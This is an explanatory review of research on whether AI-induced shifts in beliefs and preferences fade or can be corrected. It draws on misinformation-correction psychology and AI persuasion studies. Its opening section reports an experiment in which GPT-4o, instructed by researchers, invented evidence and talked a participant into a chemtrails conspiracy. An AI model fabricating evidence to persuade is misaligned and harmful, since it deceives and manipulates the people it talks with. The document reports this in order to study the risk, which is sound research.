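# Can Changes That AI Makes to Human Beliefs and Preferences Be Undone?

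## What it means for a change of mind to be reversible

AI systems change what people believe, want and do through argument, suggestion and repetition, and by selecting what people see. Whether people can undo these changes, or drift back from them without trying, affects how much persuasive power a society should tolerate in these systems. The direct evidence covers days to months, rarely longer, and researchers mean different things by "undo".

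*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes an American who was asked how likely it was that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour, and answered 49 on a scale from 0 to 100. The participant then talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that the researchers had instructed to argue for the theory and had allowed to invent evidence. The participant's rating rose to 99. After a second conversation, in which the same model rebutted the false claims, it fell to 10.

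What people want can change too, usually over a longer period. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had about 2,000 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some talked to a warm version that behaved like a would-be friend, and others to a cool, formal one. At the end, the people with the warm version expressed a stronger wish for AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points out of 100 on average. One of them might have had no interest in an AI companion at the start of the month and wanted one by the end.

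Undoing the chemtrails participant's change of mind might mean going back to 49, but that would be a slightly odd aim, since the theory is false and 10 is better than 49. It is harder to say what undoing would mean for the would-be companion user, because there may be no false statement behind the wish that anyone could take back. One could remove the chatbot, wait, or ask whether the person stands by the wish on reflection, and these could easily give different answers.

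A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. A chatbot lets a person type messages to such a model and receive replies. A feed algorithm is the software that selects and orders the posts a social media user sees. It influences people through what it shows them and how often, and typically writes nothing itself.

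The change may be in a person's beliefs, attitudes, preferences or habits. A belief is what someone takes to be true, and researchers usually measure it as confidence from 0 to 100. An attitude is how far someone is for or against something, such as a policy or a candidate. A preference is what a person would choose or wants more of, including what they want to want in the future, such as wanting to stop craving a machine's company. A habit is behaviour that a familiar situation triggers with little deliberation, such as opening an app at the bus stop.

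*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that developers commonly model human preferences as a single fixed reward function, a formula that scores outcomes, although real preferences change over time and an AI system can change them. Changes in preference are especially difficult to judge because evidence about the world can show that a belief is wrong, but people judge a change in their preferences by the preferences they now have. This raises the separate problem of whether the changed person can judge the change fairly.

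People can also reach the same belief in very different ways. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes rational persuasion as a process with open aims, in which evidence changes a person's mind only if it survives their scrutiny, whereas manipulation deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead defines manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* also distinguishes manipulation from coercion, and says philosophers still lack a worked-out and well-supported theory of manipulation. In practice, the line between persuasion and manipulation is unclear. Costello and colleagues found that a model told to use only accurate claims could still raise belief in conspiracy theories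 somewhat, apparently by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

A change of mind produced by manipulation can be easy to reverse. Fabricated evidence misled the chemtrails participant, but a short rebuttal removed the belief. A change produced by a sound argument may last for years, which is desirable. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported that conversations with a chatbot weakened conspiracy beliefs and that this welcome effect held two months later. Still, how a belief was changed plausibly affects how easily it can be changed back. Someone who knows which reason persuaded them can drop the belief when the reason fails, whereas someone who never noticed the influence has nothing specific to re-examine.

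### Four tests

To test whether a change fades by itself, a researcher waits and measures again. This fading test is the simplest of the four to describe, but one of the hardest to run for harmful persuasion. In the study by Costello and colleagues, research ethics required the researchers to give a correction to everyone the chatbot had argued into a conspiracy theory before they left. The study therefore couldn't show whether the false beliefs would have faded without a correction over, for example, two months.

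One test of whether a change of mind is reversible is whether a correction removes it. A correction is information that someone supplies afterwards to undo a false belief, and a debriefing is a correction from the experimenter. This test works best for beliefs, because they can be false. It is less useful for a desire for company, or for a habit in someone who already knows all the relevant facts.

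One test of reversibility is whether the change disappears when the AI system is withdrawn. For a single conversation, this withdrawal test is almost the same as waiting, because the conversation is over before anyone measures the change. With a feed or a companion app that people use every day, the cause is still active, so someone has to switch it off before the test can begin. Even then, the change may persist. Physicists use the term hysteresis when a state does not return after its cause is removed, because the way back differs from the way in. For example, iron placed in a magnetic field becomes a magnet and remains one after the field is removed, until heat or an opposite field demagnetizes it. Similarly, someone might let friendships lapse during a year with a companion app. Deleting the app would not restore those friendships, and rebuilding them would take a kind of effort that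 losing them did not.

The effects of taking away an AI tool are easy to misread. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that performance may drop only because the person has lost a useful tool, not because the person has changed. An accountant is slower without a spreadsheet, but this doesn't show that using spreadsheets made the accountant less capable. It is also possible to conclude wrongly that a change has been undone, since someone who stops chatting with an AI companion because the service has closed may want it as much as before.

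The final test, unaided revision, is whether the person could revise the change without help, and whether they would. Someone may know how to check a claim but never feel a reason to, or may be eager to check it but not know how. Passing the correction test is only partly reassuring, because it doesn't show that the person could revise the change alone. In the chemtrails case, the correction came from a second conversation with a chatbot, and what the participant could have managed alone is unknown.

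A change can pass one test of reversibility and fail another. People may reject all evidence against a rumour this week but forget it within a year, so the belief fails on correction and passes on fading. A habit of opening an app at breakfast stops when the app disappears but may resume the morning it returns, which makes withdrawal look more effective than it was. For the two opening cases, most of the results are missing. The chemtrails belief has been tested only for correction, and only over minutes. Kirk and colleagues measured the wish for a companion at the start and end of the month, so we don't know what happens in the weeks after the chatbot goes. In a parallel trial with a single conversation, they found no such effect of the warm version a month later, but the effect may have faded by then or may never have arisen.

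### How much of a change is left

Two numbers make the comparisons less vague. Retention is the share of an immediate effect that is still present at a later measurement. Suppose a person's belief in some claim goes from 50 to 60 during a conversation and stands at 54 a month later. Then

$$\text{retention} = \frac{54 - 50}{60 - 50} = 0.4,$$

or 40%. The reversal ratio does the same job for corrections. It is the change that a correction removes, divided by the change first induced. If the correction takes the belief from 60 back to 50,

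$$\text{reversal ratio} = \frac{60 - 50}{60 - 50} = 1.$$

A correction that stopped at 55 would score 0.5, and one that overshot to 45 would score 1.5. The chemtrails participant, who rose by 50 points and then fell by 89, scores nearly 1.8. A ratio above 1 means that the person has moved past their starting point rather than returning to it. Whether that is an improvement depends on which position is closer to the truth.

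Both numbers depend on when belief is measured, so each should be reported with the time of measurement. If the hypothetical person returns to 50 on the day of the correction but drifts up to 54 over the next two weeks, the reversal ratio falls from 1 to 0.6. A study that stopped on the day of the correction would have reported complete success. The ratio is also unreliable when the first change is small, because it divides by that change. If a conversation moves belief by one point and the correction moves it back by two, the ratio is 2, but both changes could well be noise.

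Average belief can also return to its starting point when no individual's belief has. If a chatbot raises a hundred people's belief from 50 to 60, and a correction then has no effect on half of them but lowers the other half to 40, leaving them more doubtful than they were at the start, the mean is 50 again. The reversal ratio of the average is exactly 1, yet nobody is back where they began. Real data have milder forms of this problem. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, arguing for a conspiracy theory and arguing against it moved average belief by similar amounts, 13.6 and 12.1 points. Yet only 7% of the people who heard the case for the theory shifted by 40 points or more, compared with 16% of those who heard the case against it.

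Restoring someone's old view is different from restoring their ability to revise it, and this arithmetic measures only the first. If one chatbot moves a person's belief from 50 to 60 and another moves it back to 50, the reversal gets a perfect score, but the person may be no better equipped for the next persuasive chatbot. Conversely, a person might examine the evidence carefully, with a clear head, and decide to keep the new belief while remaining able to revise it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that one can happen without the other. Over a month, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake and discussed them with a chatbot. Accuracy improved by 21% on average in the assisted sessions, but unassisted accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start. The sample is small, and the 15.3%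 figure compares people with their own earlier scores, which is a weaker comparison than it looks.

### The baseline problem

People often change their minds without AI, because they forget, read the news, grow bored, or hear a friend's opinion. A change that a chatbot made in May has therefore been undone by June if the person's belief is where it would have been in June without the conversation. Their belief before the conversation is only a rough guide to that. Since nobody can observe the same person both with and without the conversation, researchers compare a group that had it with a group that didn't.

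The standard method is a randomised trial, which assigns people to treatments by chance so that the groups differ at the outset only by luck. A control group gets no treatment or a neutral one. Researchers preregister many such trials, which means they publicly record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the results. This makes it harder to search the results afterwards for a favourable pattern.

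*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows why a comparison group matters. The study analysed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The share who said they would choose an AI to talk to about personal matters rose by 6.5 percentage points, from 25.4% to 31.9%. That rise proves little on its own, because people might have warmed to AI over the month whatever they did. The study had randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. The share rose by 11.6 points in the personal group and 9.5 in the free-choice group, but fell by 1.2 in the non-personal group. The non-personal group used the same product over the same month, so neither time nor mere familiarity explains the rise.

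Shi and colleagues call this pattern path dependence, meaning that experience with one kind of partner makes people more likely to choose that kind again. The result is slightly weakened because the groups started at different levels (31.6% for personal topics and 20.2% for non-personal ones), although the researchers adjusted for this statistically, and because fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled were included in the analysis. The final survey also came at the end of the 28 days, too early to tell whether the preference would have lasted after the daily chats stopped.

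Cohen's d measures the size of a shift by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. This makes results on different scales comparable. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The overall rise in Shi and colleagues' study has a d of 0.12, which is slight for an individual but could still matter across a population. A 95% confidence interval shows the uncertainty in an estimate. It is a range from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of a study. For the 5.8-point effect on the wish for a companion, the interval runs from 3.2 to 8.5, so the data fit poorly with either no effect or a very large one.

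A control group allows a better measure of retention. The effect at any moment is the gap between the two groups, and retention is the later gap divided by the earlier one. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen studied 375 people who held strong misconceptions about psychology. Some talked with a chatbot that addressed their misconception, some had a neutral chat, and some read a textbook-style passage. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that belief in the misconception was 36.6 points lower in the corrected group than in the neutral one immediately afterwards. Two months later the gap was 20.8 points, so retention was 57%.

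The obvious reading is that the corrected people slid back by the missing 16 points. In fact they slid back by 6. The other 10 or so came from the neutral group, whose belief fell by 9.8 points in two months although no one had corrected anything:

$$\underbrace{6.0}_{\text{corrected group rises}} + \underbrace{9.8}_{\text{neutral group falls}} = \underbrace{15.8}_{\text{gap narrows}}$$

Part of that fall may be regression to the mean. The experimenters had picked each person's most strongly held misconception, and a score chosen for being extreme tends by chance to be less extreme the next time. Dropouts also make the split less certain, since a fifth of the neutral group had left by the two-month survey. The neutral group accounts for 39% of the narrowing, instead of 62%, in the least favourable scenario that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues tried.

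"The effect faded" can mean either that the people whom the AI influenced returned to where they were, or that they kept their new position and everyone else caught up with them. The gap between groups is the right measure of what the AI caused, but finding out where people now stand requires looking at each group separately. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues add that a gap near zero is compatible with both groups having moved by the same amount. This is more likely the more people a system reaches, because a control group requires people whom the AI has not influenced. If nearly everyone is exposed to the same chatbots and feeds, directly or through friends, a comparison between groups could show no difference even though the whole population had shifted.

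## What psychology found about correcting false beliefs

Psychologists studied whether false beliefs can be corrected long before chatbots existed. They gave people invented news reports, fake test scores or accounts of childhood events that never happened, then told them the information was false and measured how much they still believed it.

### The warehouse fire

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, psychologists at the University of Michigan, published the standard experiment in 1994. Students read a booklet of short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. An early message attributes the fire to a short circuit in a closet. In the next, a police investigator reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Later messages describe oily smoke, explosions, and two firefighters in hospital after breathing toxic fumes. The investigator then writes again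 to say that the closet was empty. A control group is told from the start that the closet was empty and never reads about paint or gas.

After ten minutes on an unrelated task, the students answer questions. Some test their memory of the messages. For others, they have to infer what might have caused the explosions, why the fire was so intense, or why an insurer might refuse to pay. The inference questions don't mention the closet, so a student who answers that the gas cylinders blew up is still using the retracted report.

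Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, tested 64 students. Those who had read the retraction gave between 3.5 and 4 answers out of ten that were consistent with carelessly stored paint and gas, compared with 1.3 in the control group. Yet more than 90% of the students who had read the retraction could recall it, and excluding the few who couldn't did not change the pattern. This is the continued influence effect, in which retracted information keeps affecting people's reasoning even when they remember the retraction.

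Johnson and Seifert gave some students the retraction in the very next message, before there was any smoke or explosion to explain. Those students relied on the paint and gas just as much as those who got it later. Apparently they went back to a cause they knew to be false once they read about something it would explain, rather than failing to revise conclusions they had drawn before the retraction.

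Just thinking about paint and gas isn't enough to produce the effect. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert (1993) told one group that the alarm came from the manager of a shop across the street that sold oil paint and gas cylinders. Most of this group remembered what the shop sold, but they gave an average of only 1.1 answers involving the materials. Students who read that the materials were in the closet gave 3.9 without a retraction and 3.4 with one. When the researchers asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of all the students named the materials, so a survey with that single question would have missed most of the materials' influence.

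The original effect was probably inflated. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false*, repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers, who divided 60 points among possible explanations for the fire. People who had read the false report and its retraction gave 21.7 points to paint and gas, against 15.8 in the control group. The effect size was d = 0.69 (confidence interval 0.08 to 1.29), compared with 1.52 in 1994. The control group had never read about paint or gas, so some of the points reflect readers who would suspect flammable liquids in any warehouse fire.

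### Why people use a cause they know to be false

Psychologists have two main explanations for why people keep relying on a false claim after it is retracted, and both may be partly right. According to the model-updating account, people build a mental model of an event in which each part helps to explain the others. In a story about a fire, for example, oily smoke and explosions make sense if there was paint and gas in a closet. Retracting that claim leaves a gap, and people seem to prefer a complete but partly false model to an accurate but incomplete one. According to the retrieval-failure account, people store both the false claim and the retraction. A question about the explosions brings gas cylinders to mind automatically, whereas recalling the retraction takes effort and sometimes fails.

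The two accounts lead to different expectations about a correction that supplies another cause. If a false belief persists because the correction leaves a gap in people's explanation of what happened, a new cause should fill the gap, and a bare denial should achieve little however well people remember it. If the belief persists because people fail to retrieve the correction, a new cause should help only by making the correction easier to recall or by competing with the old cause for attention, and a simple reminder might work equally well.

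In another experiment with 81 students, Johnson and Seifert compared a denial alone with a denial followed by news that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags, which suggested arson. An answer counted as a reference to "paint and gas" if it mentioned the materials or blamed careless storage.

| What students read | Paint-and-gas answers | Arson answers | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
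| Paint and gas, no retraction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a denial | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then a denial and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

With the arson-only group as the baseline, the reversal ratio is 0.08 for the bare denial and 0.77 for the denial with a new cause. This baseline suits the bare denial less well, since those students had no arson story to turn to, but with a change of only 0.18, the ratio would still be low under a fairer one. Plain retractions usually do better than this, and in later studies they typically halved references to the false claim. But the last column of the table shows that students given a new cause still mentioned the paint and gas, without adding that the report was false, about as often as everyone else who had read of them. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued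 influence of misinformation* likewise describes complete elimination of that influence by an alternative cause as "more of an exception than the norm".

This result fits the gap account well, but the retrieval account can also explain it. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) describes a test designed to separate the two. In it, 435 people read a news report about dead fish and a closed waterworks. One source accused a company of dumping chemicals, and another withdrew the accusation. Each source was either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Half the readers learned who was speaking before they read each statement. The others found out only afterwards, though still well before the final questions.

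Hey and colleagues found that among readers who knew the sources in advance, a credible accuser strengthened the accusation's continued influence (a standardised effect of 0.35) and a credible retractor weakened it (−0.32). Among those who found out late, both effects were close to zero. If continued influence arises when people retrieve what they have read, learning late that the accuser was only a blogger should still have helped them discount the accusation, but it made no detectable difference. The researchers also asked readers partway through the report how they understood the event. The more their understanding still relied on the false cause after the retraction, the more it tended to influence their answers at the end. The two sets of questions overlap, since both ask what people think happened, and part of the retractor's effect did not operate through the understanding that the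 earlier questions measured. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with an account based purely on retrieval.

### How well corrections work on average

Walter and Tukachinsky's (2019) meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined the results of 32 studies with 6,527 participants into one estimate. It found that corrections do not entirely remove the effect of misinformation. The average remaining effect was small, a correlation of −0.05 (a d of roughly 0.1), and much smaller than in the warehouse experiments. Its p-value was 0.045, just below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

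Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview, or came from the source of the misinformation. They worked less well when the false claim had a credible source, when people had already come across it several times, or when the correction was delayed.

Chan and Albarracin's 2023 meta-analysis was more pessimistic about science misinformation, putting the average success of debunking it at a d of 0.11, not distinguishable from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, traced this null result to averaging together two different quantities, how much a correction reduces a false belief and how much of the misinformation's effect remains afterward. Suppose a false article raises belief from 30 to 70 and a correction lowers it to 50. The correction removed 20 points,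 and 20 points persist. Counting the first as +20 and the second as −20 gives an average of zero, although the correction undid half the damage. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to telling a dieter who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five that the diet had no effect.

In their *Reply to* Butler and colleagues, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended the pooling. They argued that only 28% of the experiments had measured both quantities, and that the published results for each appeared biased in opposite directions, so combining them gave a more balanced set. But they also reported the effect of corrections alone (d = 0.39, confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50) and said they had never claimed corrections do nothing. An earlier meta-analysis by Chan and colleagues, on corrections more generally, had put the effect between 1.14 and 1.33. The gap between these figures is a good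 reason not to treat any of them as the strength of corrections in general. Simmons, who recalculated the science figure as 0.48, warns against citing even his own number because the underlying studies differ too much for their average to be meaningful.

### The backfire effect

In 2010, a political science study suggested that correcting a false belief could strengthen it. In *When Corrections Fail*, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave people mock news articles, some of which included a correction of a misleading political claim. Conservatives who read that Iraq had not possessed weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had. This became known as the backfire effect, and a correction that backfires would have a negative reversal ratio.

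The effect proved difficult to replicate. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and tested 52 issues, choosing polarised ones where backfire seemed most likely. No correction triggered it. Their results are much stronger evidence than the original one because they cover many more issues and people. However, the results are for groups, and a correction may still strengthen some individuals' false beliefs.

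Another version of the worry is that a correction usually has to repeat the false claim, which makes the claim more familiar and can make it seem truer. If this outweighed the correction, fact-checkers would do better not to mention the claim. But *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, a study that tracked readers' eye movements, found that retractions reduced the original claim's influence more when they explicitly reminded readers of it. Readers also remembered those retractions better. Seeing the old and new explanations together may help people notice that they conflict and replace the old one with the new one.

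### Debriefing and belief perseverance

These experiments concern beliefs about strangers and distant events, but Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, planted beliefs that people held about themselves. Their participants, 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates, tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and then received fake scores. The researchers had decided in advance who would "succeed" and who would "fail", and afterwards they explained this thoroughly. Participants understood and accepted the explanation, yet those who had "succeeded" still rated their ability higher than those who had "failed". People who had watched someone else do the task also kept their false impressions of that person. Psychologists call this belief perseverance.

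Ross and colleagues found that debriefing worked much better when experimenters not only revealed that the scores were fake but also explained belief perseverance, telling participants that first impressions tend to outlive the evidence for them. This "process" debriefing was generally enough to remove the false self-perceptions. A warning in advance can also help, though less completely. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people who had read a detailed description of the continued influence effect relied less on retracted information, but still relied on it somewhat.

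Researchers who mislead participants often rely on a debriefing to undo any harm, and American ethics boards require one. However, *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* says there is little evidence that debriefings undo harm. Like the version that failed in 1975, an ordinary debriefing tells people that the information was false and leaves them to work out what else to reconsider.

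### Conclusions that outlive the claim

Suppose a newspaper reports that a charity's treasurer stole from the charity. A reader concludes that she is greedy, that she would probably cheat on her taxes too, and that he doesn't like her. The next day the paper reports that no money is missing, and the reader accepts this completely. The correction removes his evidence that she is greedy, but it doesn't mention greed or give him any evidence that she is generous. Unless he remembers where his opinion came from, he has no obvious reason to revisit it.

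van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, tested this explanation in two preregistered experiments, with 263 Americans and 429 Dutch adults. Participants read a news article about a fictional fraud, and some then read a correction. The corrections reduced belief in the fraud more than they reduced beliefs about what the accused person was like and how they would tend to behave. In the Dutch experiment this held across several formats of correction. It would also make sense of the fake test scores. Participants gave up the score readily enough, but not the idea that they were good or bad judges of people.

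Such conclusions don't always survive a correction. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) had people form an impression of "John" from 27 statements about his behaviour. Most were neutral, but one was an accusation, such as that he had an affair with his best friend's wife. After the accusation was retracted, their impressions recovered fully in two of three experiments. The false statement may have been easier to drop because a list of unrelated facts gives a reader less to build on than a news story does. This is a guess, though, because the researchers had deliberately included a detail that fitted the accusation.

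A reversal ratio therefore depends on which belief the researcher measures. Someone can score 1 on the claim and 0.5 on the opinion they formed because of it. The opinion often matters more, since it guides a vote or a decision about whom to trust.

### Fading and repetition

The effect of a correction fades over time. Chae, Groeling and Song, in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2025), followed nearly 7,000 people across two experiments and found that fact-checks changed beliefs at once, but that most of the improvement disappeared within two weeks. The improvement lasted significantly longer when people received reminders to think about accuracy or brief prompts that took them back to the facts. The researchers concluded that people had not necessarily forgotten the correction, but that it had stopped coming to mind. This is much closer to the retrieval account than to the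 gap account. The two accounts may therefore describe different stages, with an incomplete mental model on the day of the correction and a correction that becomes harder to recall over the following weeks.

The difference in accuracy between people who saw a correction and people who didn't can shrink over time, either because the corrected people return to the false belief or because the uncorrected people become more accurate. Only people who have returned to the false belief need another correction.

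The effect of a correction can last longer than two weeks. Corbett and Tangen's chatbot conversations kept more than half of their effect for two months. One plausible reason is that a long conversation explains more than a single fact-check, though the two differ in many other ways. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that debunking works best when it explains in detail why the claim is wrong.

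Repeating a correction reduces the false claim's continued influence, but hearing the claim several times beforehand makes a later correction less effective. A single fact-check would therefore probably do less for someone who has heard a rumour every day for a month than for someone who has heard it once.

### Planted memories

*Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed* (2021), by Aileen Oeberst and colleagues, tested whether false memories of one's own life can be undone. These might be the hardest false beliefs to remove, because they seem to come from personal experience. Over three interviews, and with help from participants' parents, the researchers suggested to participants that invented childhood events had really happened. Participants formed false memories of 27% of the events under mild suggestion and 56% under heavy suggestion.

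A new interviewer then explained that a memory can come from family stories or photographs, and that repeated questioning can create false ones. The rates fell to about 15% and 25%, roughly where they had been after the first interview. A year later, only 5% remained. By then the researchers had told everyone which events were invented, so the final figure reflects both that disclosure and any forgetting during the year. The follow-up is still one of the longest for any attempt to undo a false belief, and the true memories remained largely intact.

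*Unringing the bell* found a similar recovery over a shorter period. Before the debriefing, 52% of participants believed that an invented event had happened to them. This fell to 6.8% immediately afterwards and was 8% three days later. The immediate drop gives a reversal ratio of 0.87, assuming that nobody would have believed in the event without the experiment. False memories faded more slowly than false beliefs. The share of participants who reported remembering the event fell from 13.8% to 11% on the day of the debriefing and to 6% three days later.

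Some people keep a false memory but stop believing it, apparently because they have learned how they came to have it. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* used doctored videos to persuade 20 people that they had performed actions they had not. After a debriefing, they believed in the faked actions no more than in actions they had neither performed nor seen in a doctored video, but the results for memory were less clear-cut. In *Debriefing works*, people no longer believed most of the false memories of fake news stories that remained a week after a detailed debriefing.

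These reversals look more successful than the warehouse retraction, and the gap account may explain why. Telling someone that a closet was empty leaves the explosions unexplained. But someone who learns that a researcher invented a childhood event, and how the interviews made it feel familiar, has an explanation for why they seem to remember it. The correction also comes from the people responsible for the falsehood, which Walter and Tukachinsky found to be an advantage.

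### What to expect from any source of false belief

None of these mechanisms depends on who or what produced the false claim. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found no significant difference between how much readers relied on misinformation from AI and on misinformation from people. The data were about three times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. Debunking the AI's claims reduced readers' reliance on them, but discrediting the AI in advance did not detectably reduce it.

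A false belief should be hardest to correct when it explains a lot, when people have heard it repeatedly from a source they trust, and when they have had time to draw further conclusions from it. A month of conversations with a fluent chatbot or a persuasive relative could meet all of these conditions. Either could also correct the belief well by admitting that the claim was false, explaining why in detail, and giving the true account. If AI-induced beliefs behave like other false beliefs, an immediate correction of this kind should remove most of the belief in the claim itself. It should have less effect on opinions built on the claim, and some of its effect should wear off within two weeks unless something reminds people of the correction.

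## How long attitude change from an AI conversation lasts

Researchers usually measure AI persuasion a few minutes after the conversation ends, and few contact the same people again. Those who do nearly always find that some of the change remains weeks or months later. Between about a seventh and all of the initial change remains, depending on the topic, how long the researchers waited and how they calculated the share.

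The best-known early follow-up is by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024). They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against the theory with evidence that answered each person's own reasons. Belief fell by about 20% and had not recovered two months later, which suggested that the effects of a single AI conversation could last unusually long. But the model was arguing for something true, and political attitudes have since been found to return much further toward where they started.

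### Political attitudes after a month

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which British adults rated a policy from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for one side, and rated the policy again. A month after the first experiment, the researchers surveyed people who had talked with GPT-4o. The model's effect compared with a control group had fallen from 8.80 points to 3.17 (36% of the original effect) in conversations about ten selected policies, and from 8.99 to 3.75 (42%) in conversations about a much wider range of policies. The 95% confidence interval for the 3.17 points runs from 2.14 to 4.19, so between a quarter and a half of the original effect on those ten policies may have remained. These figures cover only people who answered both surveys.

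Some participants in the same experiment read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o instead of talking with it. The message moved attitudes by 6.05 points at first, and about half of that effect (3.00 points) remained a month later. The conversation's effect was 2.75 points larger than the message's at first, but only 0.17 points larger after a month. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that this decrease in the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.019). The conversation was clearly more persuasive at first, but the additional persuasion seems to have been mostly temporary.

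Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied attitudes toward candidates instead of policies. Before the 2024 US presidential election, participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump), then had a three-round conversation with a model that argued for one of the two. The psychology news site PsyPost, in *AI can change political opinions*, reports that the conversations shifted preferences by nearly four points and that about a third of the shift remained more than a month later.

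Lin and colleagues calculated that third by using each person's change immediately after the conversation to predict the same person's change at the follow-up, and took the slope of the best-fitting line as the share that persists. This differs from the retention defined earlier, which compares the groups again at the later date. Their simulations support reading the slope this way, but careless answers can still bias it in either direction. A careless answer just after the conversation lowers the slope because it looks like a change that later disappears. If the careless answer comes before the conversation, it raises the slope, because both changes are measured from that answer and the error looks like a change that lasts. The researchers controlled for the first answer, but this does not fully remove the problem. Comparing the people who heard the case for Harris with those who heard the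 case for Trump again at the follow-up would avoid it.

About 16% of the American participants didn't return for the follow-up. Lin and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming that these people had reverted fully to their original views. This assumption would lower retention from one third to roughly 28%, which is still well above zero.

Both experiments debriefed participants, which could have made the attitude change fade faster. Lin and colleagues told participants at the end of the session that the model had instructions to persuade them and that its messages were not impartial advice. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave a similar explanation and encouraged anyone whose views had changed to reflect on how and why. These debriefings were much weaker than the correction in the chemtrails study because they did not rebut particular claims. People persuaded by a covert campaign would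 never receive a debriefing.

### Ten months later

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up so far. In three of its experiments, six AI models and several groups of human persuaders argued for one of ten British policies. In September 2026 the researchers invited all the participants back, and 2,782 of them, about 69%, rated the policies again. Five to ten months had passed, with a median of ten.

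The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so 14% of it remained. The confidence interval for the 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3, so the share that remained might be anywhere from 3% to 26%. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but they used the same statistical models as for the original results.

A fourth experiment measured real donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. When participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues could no longer detect any effect.

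Some of the change that disappeared in these studies may not have been real persuasion. People who answer the same question twice within half an hour can guess what the researcher hopes to see, or may feel they should acknowledge the other side after a long argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that this doesn't easily explain effects that last for months. That is a good argument that the 1.9 points that lasted were real, but it doesn't apply to the 11 points that faded. If either tendency inflated the first measurement, the retention figures understate how well real persuasion lasts.

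### Studies that found little or no fading

Several smaller studies report that nearly all of the attitude change lasted, usually over about two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to shift their ratings and four with a neutral chatbot. Forty-seven of them returned after 14 to 16 days.

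Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over those two weeks. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating on the nine-point scale went from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately and to 6.81 at the follow-up. But ratings of the neutral scenarios also fell, from 5.58 to 5.55 and then 5.38. Subtracting that decline gives

$$\text{immediate effect} = 0.50 - 0.03 = 0.47, \qquad \text{later effect} = 0.67 - 0.20 = 0.47.$$

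The shift towards leniency therefore lasted in full but did not grow. The shift towards strictness was larger and rose slightly, from 1.25 points to about 1.5 after the same subtraction. However, only 26 people contributed to it, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two dates.

The design is also a problem because the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, for leniency if someone had rated an act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. Regression to the mean would move ratings in the same direction, and it would have little effect on the neutral scenarios, whose ratings averaged close to the middle. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this explanation, but choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have been a simpler safeguard.

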